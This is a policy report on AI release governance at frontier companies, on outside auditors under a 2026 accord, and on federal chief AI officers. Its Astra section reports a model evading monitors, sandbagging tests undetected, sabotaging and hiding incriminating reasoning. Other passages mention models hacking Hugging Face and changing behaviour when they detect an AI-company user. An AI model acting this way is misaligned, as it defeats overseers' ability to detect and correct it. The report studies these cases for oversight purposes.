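OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the work on severe risks that informs the Safety Advisory Group's decisions. In December 2025, Rogelberg reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that the company was seeking someone for the post and that Altman had warned it would be stressful. The exact maximum base pay was $555,000, according to Tang in *OpenAI names Dylan Scandinaro, who worked on AGI safety at Anthropic*. That is almost three times the top of the US federal pay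 scale that IFP used to estimate the cost of a larger CAISI.

OpenAI filled the post by February with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. By comparison, the EU AI Office's post of lead scientific adviser was still empty about a year after applications closed. The leading companies can evidently fill an important safety post quickly when they want to. But OpenAI did so by hiring from a competitor, which leaves the total number of experienced people unchanged. Several former OpenAI employees had also gone to Anthropic by July, according to Chang's *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (2026).

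OpenAI reorganised its safety work that same month. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also describes his replacement as an executive in charge of both teams. There is a reasonable case for the merger, because safety staff who sit with researchers learn about a new model sooner and can influence its training. The drawback is that one person is now responsible for both the speed of research and the objections to it, so a disagreement between the two teams may never reach Altman.

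Sources also disagree about whether the preparedness team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Both could be partly right if OpenAI moved some of the work elsewhere but kept a smaller team. This matters for release decisions because the Safety Advisory Group can only review what somebody has tested and written down.

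### From pause to release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in August 2026 is the best recent example of a company's safety framework in use. In July, some of OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that on 7 August it found early evidence that Astra, which had no part in that attack, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

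For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused part of its AI development over safety concerns until then. OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing at the Critical threshold, but no law forced it to comply. Altman wrote on X that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities got ahead of safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

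OpenAI also gave some ordinary staff the power to stop work on a model. Automated monitors check what its models do in training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams about likely serious breaches. If those teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

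Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI concluded that it might be Critical. By then OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that can, with suitable tools, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. OpenAI had announced that it would at first limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers.

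The evidence on whether Astra was safe enough was mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI gave more weight to the simulation result because the evasion had mostly occurred when testers asked for it. That judgement was defensible, but somebody had to make it, and that person has less chance of noticing a mistake when a model is harder to monitor, even if it behaves better.

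OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the awkward results, but it did not say who accepted the remaining risk or what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. Its account of the August pause does not say who ordered it or mention the Safety and Security Committee. Outsiders therefore know very little about the decision to release Astra, although they know quite a lot about Astra itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that workloads without the new safeguards stopped until staff could bring them up to standard, so the pause seems to have had practical effects.

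OpenAI appears to have missed one of its commitments. In April 2025 it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its finding about Astra, it was still planning the update, and it seems to have released the model under the old version. The executives who approved Astra had to decide what protection was sufficient for a Critical model before the company had finished revising its rules for such models.

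### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's process resembles those of the other two companies up to the approval step. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff test a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. If the model reaches a "critical capability level", they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must then agree before the release. The framework's one-paragraph section on governance does not name a body or post.

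Elsewhere, Google (2026) identifies the approving body as Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors provides broader oversight. It is unclear from these documents whether the council can overrule the forum, or what happens if the forum's members disagree. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. The framework's February 2025 version was more specific, naming three internal councils that could approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level.

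Nobody outside Google can assess the qualifications of forum members the company does not name, and there is no identifiable person to question after a bad release. The forum may still be good and its members well qualified. Alphabet also earns most of its money from other products, so its executives may feel less pressure to release a particular model than those at a company with little else to sell.

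Public information about Meta and xAI is older and less detailed. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, unnamed senior decision-makers conducted the final review. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to assign each major risk to an "owner" on its staff. Neither company described a body like Anthropic's Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

### The quality of what executives read

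All three leading companies accept that their tests are not conclusive. OpenAI's advisory group makes a "holistic" judgement from the available evidence, and Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Executives therefore need to judge the reasoning in a risk assessment as well as read the scores.

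METR had an unusual opportunity to check one of these assessments. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

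METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct in July, but the main reason for it weakens as models become more capable. An executive who takes in only the word "low" could approve the next model for the same reason after it no longer holds. Amodei and Kaplan have the technical background to notice this, but a trustee or director with a career in charities, law or software sales would depend more on someone pointing it out.

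METR's review also came too late to affect the original decision. According to Axios, Anthropic had said on 14 August that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This appears to be the report METR reviewed. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the RSO have already approved a report by the time outside reviewers comment on it. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the Trust, and the company asks for their comments within 30 days.

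Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The Trust's new power to request a review at any time is valuable because it does not depend on executives first reaching the unwelcome conclusion that a model has crossed it.

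### Employees who disagree

Staff who know the evidence can object inside the company, talk to outsiders or leave. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of model training at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, did not dispute how seriously its staff take the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

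Coxon and Hubinger seem to hold similar beliefs about the risk, but one left and the other stayed. They disagree about what a responsible person should do at a company that is building the technology anyway. More technical knowledge would not settle that disagreement, so expertise alone cannot settle a release decision either.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.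 In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be true. A researcher trying to give an evaluator what it needs can share more than the rules allow, and a company that wants to protect secrets can punish him more harshly than the breach deserves. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was without the investigation's evidence. However serious it was, employees who have just watched three colleagues lose their jobs may keep quiet about a possible violation, even though OpenAI's framework allows any employee to raise concerns. The Safety Advisory Group would then hear fewer objections, and Altman would get a recommendation that looked more unanimous than it was.

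On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

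"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the technical staff, so the report is weak evidence of how staff opinion is divided. It is better evidence that executives have heard the objection, since both companies replied without denying the concern. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic is right that internal use would not remove the risk, particularly if a company lets such a model do much of its research. It would also prevent customers, security firms and rival researchers from finding problems, as they often do after a release.

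All three frameworks cover some internal use. Google requires approval for high-risk internal use of certain models, and OpenAI reviews internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. If the companies start keeping their best models to themselves, the decision to use a model internally will become at least as important as the decision to sell it, and fewer outsiders will know about that decision.

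### Expertise and commercial pressure

One view is that the companies should decide because they understand their models best. There is strong evidence of their expertise. OpenAI itself discovered Astra's ability to hack and to evade monitors, and it stopped part of its training at considerable cost, although no regulator had asked it to. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion after a critical review. Government testers have fewer staff and less money, and they depend on the companies for access.

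Critics reply that knowing about a risk does not remove the reasons to accept it. The best evidence for this is that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let the companies consider rivals' models when deciding how much protection is enough. Google states the reasoning most plainly, saying that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

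Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, and that its 2025 revision left room for releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had released a similar one. The two scales are not quite equivalent, because the older rule measured risk after safeguards and the newer thresholds measure what a model can do. The revision still loosened OpenAI's policy, and Anthropic loosened its own in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did.

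A company that cites its rivals to justify a release may have motives other than profit. If a dangerous capability is already widely available, withholding one more model that has it may protect nobody. But every company can make this argument. If Anthropic cites OpenAI's model and Google cites Anthropic's, each release can seem to add no risk while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic's rule that the board and the Trust must approve a decision made on these grounds is a sensible response, and neither of the other two frameworks has an equivalent.

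The three companies have different leaders, boards and histories, yet they have reached similar rules about competitors. That suggests incentives matter more than who is in charge, although the rules may also be similar because staff move between the companies and read each other's frameworks. In August, however, OpenAI paused some of its training while Anthropic said it had no need to, which shows that competition leaves executives some freedom. The two companies were dealing with different models and incidents, so the contrast is weak evidence of whose leaders are more cautious.

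The leading companies seem to have enough people who can judge the evidence, at least in the posts closest to a release decision, but too few who also have power over the result and lose nothing by saying no. Kaplan knows the evidence but has a large stake in the company, as Amodei did when he had to judge the flaw in Fable 5. Members of OpenAI's advisory group depend on the company's leaders for reappointment. Kolter comes closest to meeting all three conditions, as a machine learning researcher who chairs a committee with the authority to delay a release, but there is no publicly known case of the committee using that authority.

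It would be more useful to have outside reviewers finish earlier than to replace the companies' experts with officials who know less, which would probably make release decisions worse. Anthropic's policy already anticipates that outside reviewers might one day finish before the board and the Trust see a Risk Report. If the reviewers finished before the chief executive and the RSO signed it, METR's doubts about the monitoring would reach people who could still change the plan. The board and the Trust could also vote on every model that crosses a dangerous threshold and publish their reasons. Those reasons would matter most if the board and the Trust ever voted no, because in 2023 OpenAI's directors had the power to overrule Altman but lost the argument with their own staff within days.

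## The supply of outside auditors for AI companies

Six companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. An outside auditor is a person or firm that checks an AI company's safety claims or controls without being on its staff. All six can probably meet the deadline, because nobody has defined who counts as an auditor. They are much less certain to find enough people who understand frontier models and are independent enough to give them bad news.

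### What the auditors are to check

The promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
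- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent "auditor or evaluator" from outside assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The auditor's task is to check controls, not to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. An auditor could truthfully report that a monitoring system works as designed even if the design misses a serious danger.

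The accord had no dates until the companies met the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed.

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and dates for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
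| Adopt basic standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

Auditors normally compare what a company does with written criteria, but these auditors will arrive up to a month before the criteria are available. The extra time will usefully let them learn the company's systems, but they may also help write the criteria and then audit their own work. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, warns about a similar conflict in *Schellman CEO* (2026), saying that a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls under review.

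The auditors have no deadline, so the board committees may have no audit to read at their January meetings. The pledges are also voluntary. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

### Demand from Europe, California and Congress

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) creates a more specific demand for auditors. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could cause severe, large-scale harm, in addition to doing their own tests. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse companies from outside testing. Meta, which signed the American accord, declined to sign the European code.

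California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to explain publicly how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required annual independent audits.

The main disagreement in Congress is over who may audit AI companies. The draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the federal testing centre license outside auditors. Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

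A licence would set a minimum level of competence, and an auditor who could lose it would have a reason to resist pressure from a client. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, adds that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Audit firms have an interest in this argument, since they already hold accreditations and employ people who know how to get more. Small research groups might find a licence harder to get, although they include some of the best technical evaluators. CAISI would also have to decide what a competent auditor needs to know, and it barely has enough staff to test models.

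Anthropic's approach would keep the pool of auditors as large as possible, but it would also let each company, including Anthropic, choose an evaluator that asks easy questions. A reasonable compromise would be to regulate conflicts of interest first. Officials could require auditors to disclose their commercial ties and bar them from reviewing controls they designed, long before anyone agrees on an exam for AI auditors.

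### Who could do the work

Desai divides potential auditors into two groups. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. Assurance professionals, who mostly work for accounting, consulting and security firms, know how to examine a company's controls, records and management. She thinks audits need both groups, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

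| Organisation | Type | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit technical evaluator | Reviews Anthropic's risk reports and has staff inside the company |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit technical research group | Tested OpenAI's internal monitoring with METR |
| SecureBio | Non-profit specialising in biological risk | Evaluator for Anthropic |
| Transluce | Non-profit AI laboratory | Studies how models change their behaviour for different users |
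| Faculty | AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture | Will test Anthropic's models and safeguards |
| Booz Allen | Defence and technology contractor | Evaluates AI systems for clients |
| Schellman, A-LIGN | Security and compliance auditors | Audit technology companies |
| EY | Accounting firm | Advises boards on the accord |

The technical non-profits are small. METR had a few dozen staff in 2025, while Faculty had more than 400 when Accenture announced in January 2026 that it was buying the company. But most of Faculty's staff build AI systems for clients, and probably only a minority have tested a frontier model for dangerous behaviour. The large accounting firms employ hundreds of thousands of people, but their size is a poor guide to how many of them could do such testing. EY was already offering boards advice in early November, in Duggan's *What boards need to know about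 the White House Accord* (2026).

Government testers at AISI and CAISI have some of the relevant expertise, but a company cannot hire them as auditors. If the private market for auditors grows quickly, audit firms will probably recruit some of them.

Recent work by Transluce shows why an auditor needs technical knowledge. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. An auditor who only confirms that a company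 ran its tests and filed the results would miss this change in behaviour.

Technical evaluators also have gaps. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt.

Much of the most demanding work has gone to METR. In 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and tested OpenAI's monitoring. AISI was also arranging for METR to review the July hacking incident. If METR lost its funding or its reputation, or if the FTC's investigation of it went badly, there would be no obvious replacement.

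### How many auditors six companies would need

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) gives a rough measure of the effort an outside audit can take. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks (six person-weeks in total) testing how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents, with deep access to the company's systems.

Suppose that all six signatories had a review of this kind every quarter, that each review took the same effort, and that an auditor works 44 weeks a year. There would be 24 reviews a year:

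24 × 6 = 144 person-weeks, and 144 ÷ 44 = 3.3 full-time auditors.

This estimate is certainly too low, because auditors also have to prepare, negotiate access, write up their findings and argue about them. METR and Redwood examined the system as it stood on 21 July, and METR published the results on 22 October. If this other work takes twice as long as the testing, each review needs 18 person-weeks, and the total rises to about 10 auditors.

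The accord also covers more than the monitoring of internal agents. If a full audit has five parts of similar size (for example, agent monitoring, alignment, cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical risks), six companies need about 49 auditors.

The number of auditors needed depends on how the work is organised. Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Teams of that size at all six signatories would take 36 people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. If each of the six companies had 30 distinct roles, they would need 180 auditors in total.

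| Assumption | Auditors needed for six companies |
|---|---|
| Quarterly review of agent monitoring, testing time only | 3–4 |
| The same, with preparation and writing | About 10 |
| Five reviews of that size every quarter | About 49 |
| Six auditors inside each company | 36 |
| One auditor for each of 30 roles | 180 |

The real number could be lower for Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company, and higher if more companies sign the accord. But even 49 people is about half of AISI's technical staff. Finding them by 31 December would be difficult, though not over several years. The estimate depends far more on what an audit includes than on the number of companies, and the accord largely lets the companies and their auditors decide what to include.

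Money does not seem to be the main constraint either. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that averages at least $400 million a year, more than four times AISI's budget. Much of it may go on computing or on training consultants, so it is hard to predict how many auditors it will add.

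Outside auditors need no required qualifications, so an AI company can appoint almost any firm, and a shortage of qualified auditors will not show up as vacancies. Instead, underqualified firms will probably fill the posts. A familiar accounting firm could produce a well-organised report on the AI company's procedures even if no one on the audit team knew how to get past the company's monitors.

### Payment, access and personal ties

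In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Yet it is paying Accenture, and according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), it acknowledged this problem in the same announcement and said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has a further commercial interest because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

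METR says it takes no money from frontier companies, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, but it still needs their permission to see anything. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose which kinds of evidence were missing, but readers cannot check whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

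Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. But a detail can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and Anthropic decides which reason applies. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

Personal ties are harder to regulate than fees. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. He had previously held posts at OpenAI, Anthropic's Trust and CAISI. An Anthropic employee also recently left to join METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close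 to the leading companies.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

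The point about authority is correct. The claim that METR's ties make it useless is weaker, because METR publicly criticised Anthropic's July risk report and found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Strict accounting rules would also exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work, since they learned it at the companies or alongside people who work there. Barring auditors from reviewing a former employer for a year or two would exclude fewer experts than barring everyone with industry ties.

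Placing auditors inside a company gives them access to its staff, which Chiodo says is mainly what they need, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. But he worries that auditors who go to staff drinks on Friday nights will find it difficult to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Rotating the auditors every year or so would preserve some of the access but would require more auditors.

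### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much an auditor's report depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private audit firm to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator, so a firm that reported high readings risked losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

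Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

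Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. They already knew how to measure pollution, and their reports improved because the researchers had changed their incentives. The trial could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the same plants got all three.

### What carries over to AI

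The lesson about payment applies best to AI. AI companies now choose their own auditors, and an auditor that wants to keep a large client has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. The effect is probably not the same size, because Gujarat's auditors competed for routine work, while METR takes no fees from the companies and has a research reputation to protect. Consulting and accounting firms are more like the Gujarat auditors, particularly if they sell other services to the same client.

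Repeat measurements would work for only some AI audits. An engineer can check a chimney reading by taking another. A second team could check whether a company's monitors catch a set of planted sabotage attempts, or whether they cover every training run. But no instrument can measure the chance that a future model will cause a catastrophe, so two honest and competent auditors could disagree about it. Better incentives would make auditors more willing to report what they find, but wouldn't improve their skill.

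Assigning auditors to AI companies at random works only if any auditor in the pool can do the job. METR does so much of the difficult work that random assignment today might send an unprepared firm to the company with the most dangerous model. It would make more sense to start by paying auditors centrally, and to add random assignment once there are several capable teams.

Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish plants. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. A more truthful report may therefore change less at an AI company than it did at a plant in Gujarat, unless the company has to publish it or send it to someone with power over releases.

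Paying auditors centrally would be affordable. At $350,000 each, the figure IFP used for posts at CAISI, 49 auditors would cost about $17 million a year, or less than $3 million per company. Even at $1 million per auditor, each company would pay about $8 million a year.

Deciding who would run the fund is harder. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. The idea follows a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could collect the fees and assign the auditors, but if the companies controlled its board, they could choose lenient auditors together instead of separately. The stockbrokers' regulator answers to a government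 agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission's nearest equivalent for AI would be CAISI, which has no power over the companies.

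## Chief AI officers and technical hiring in US federal agencies

Federal agencies use AI to investigate suspects, diagnose patients and judge claims for benefits. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, about five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The agencies classed 445 of these as "high-impact". Every agency must have a chief AI officer, but somebody else can approve a high-impact system.

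### How an agency approves a high-impact use

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the current rules in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, health, safety or access to public services, among other things. OMB lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets benefits. Approval then works as follows:

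1. An official decides whether the use is high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use does not belong in the category must tell the chief AI officer in writing, and the officer can overrule that decision.
2. Staff test the system and plan for the risks they find. If the supplier won't show them the model, they can put questions to it and study the answers.
3. Staff write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights.
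4. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system looks for gaps.
5. The official who will accept the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment.
6. Once the system is in use, staff monitor it and train its operators. People it has harmed should be able to get a human review and appeal.

The chief AI officer sets up this process, keeps a list of the agency's AI uses, checks that staff follow the rules and advises the head of the agency. Someone much more junior can sign off on the risk, because OMB wants officials to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level". It encourages agencies to choose people accountable for the programme's results. These officials know the work and will have to answer for a failure. But they may also badly want the system to go live, like the head of digital services in the hospital example, and the reviewer can warn them but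 not stop them.

Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard. The officer must find in writing that following the rule would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work, tell OMB within 30 days, and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary. The officer can also exempt small, short pilots from the safeguards. This power could matter more than waivers, since nearly 60% of the uses for which Brookings had information were pilots or had not yet started.

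The 2025 rules replaced the Biden administration's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024).

| | 2024 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide that a listed use is not high-risk | Only the chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment | Another official, who must notify the chief AI officer |
| When OMB hears of that decision | Within 30 days | When it asks |
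| Who can waive a safeguard | Only the chief AI officer | Only the chief AI officer |
| Discrimination | Agencies must test for unequal results and reduce them | The impact assessment must cover effects on civil rights |
| Lowest grade for the officer at smaller agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The most important change is in the first row, because an agency needs no waiver for a use it has decided is not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those that agencies had considered risky in 2024, 85% kept the label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some of the 32 help sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be correct, but it depends on how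 often FBI agents look beyond the threats the software ranks highest.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, has since taken a similar view of hiring. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, but OPM told agencies in August that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

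Agencies have also been slow to document their safeguards. In the 2025 lists, they left out some of the required information about risks for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use. Some of this work may have been unfinished because the April 2026 deadline had not yet passed, but the earlier rules had required similar safeguards since December 2024.

### Who the chief AI officers are

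Most chief AI officers also hold another post. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) identified 80 officers named on government websites in October 2024, 71 of whom held a second post. In a 2025 FedScoop list, 13 of 17 officers also ran their agency's information technology, data or technology office. Some officers told Wang and colleagues that a small agency does not have enough AI work for a full-time post. Those at larger agencies said questions from Congress, oversight bodies and the press could crowd out the rest of the job.

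The 80 officers knew government technology well, but most had little background in AI. Forty-five had worked in technology outside government, but only a minority of those had worked in AI. Thirty-two had an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 34 had one in another subject, and three had a doctorate in computer science. Degrees are a crude measure of expertise, because someone who has run an agency's databases for 20 years may know where its data are unreliable. But one person interviewed for the study thought the council where the officers meet had too little knowledge of AI.

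Only the Justice Department had appointed somebody from outside government, the computer scientist Jonathan Mayer. Mayer left in early 2025, and GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* still listed the post's holder as "Unknown" on 19 October 2026. It also listed the holder as unknown at five of the other 24 agencies: Energy, Homeland Security, Housing, Social Security and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Seven more had acting officers. At least nine people who held one of these posts, or a similar one, have left since the start of 2025, two of them for jobs at other federal agencies.

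An agency marked "unknown" may still have someone doing the job. Homeland Security, for example, has an acting chief information officer who may also be responsible for AI. But if a trade publication cannot find out who is responsible for AI at the Justice Department, someone the police have wrongly identified has little chance of doing so.

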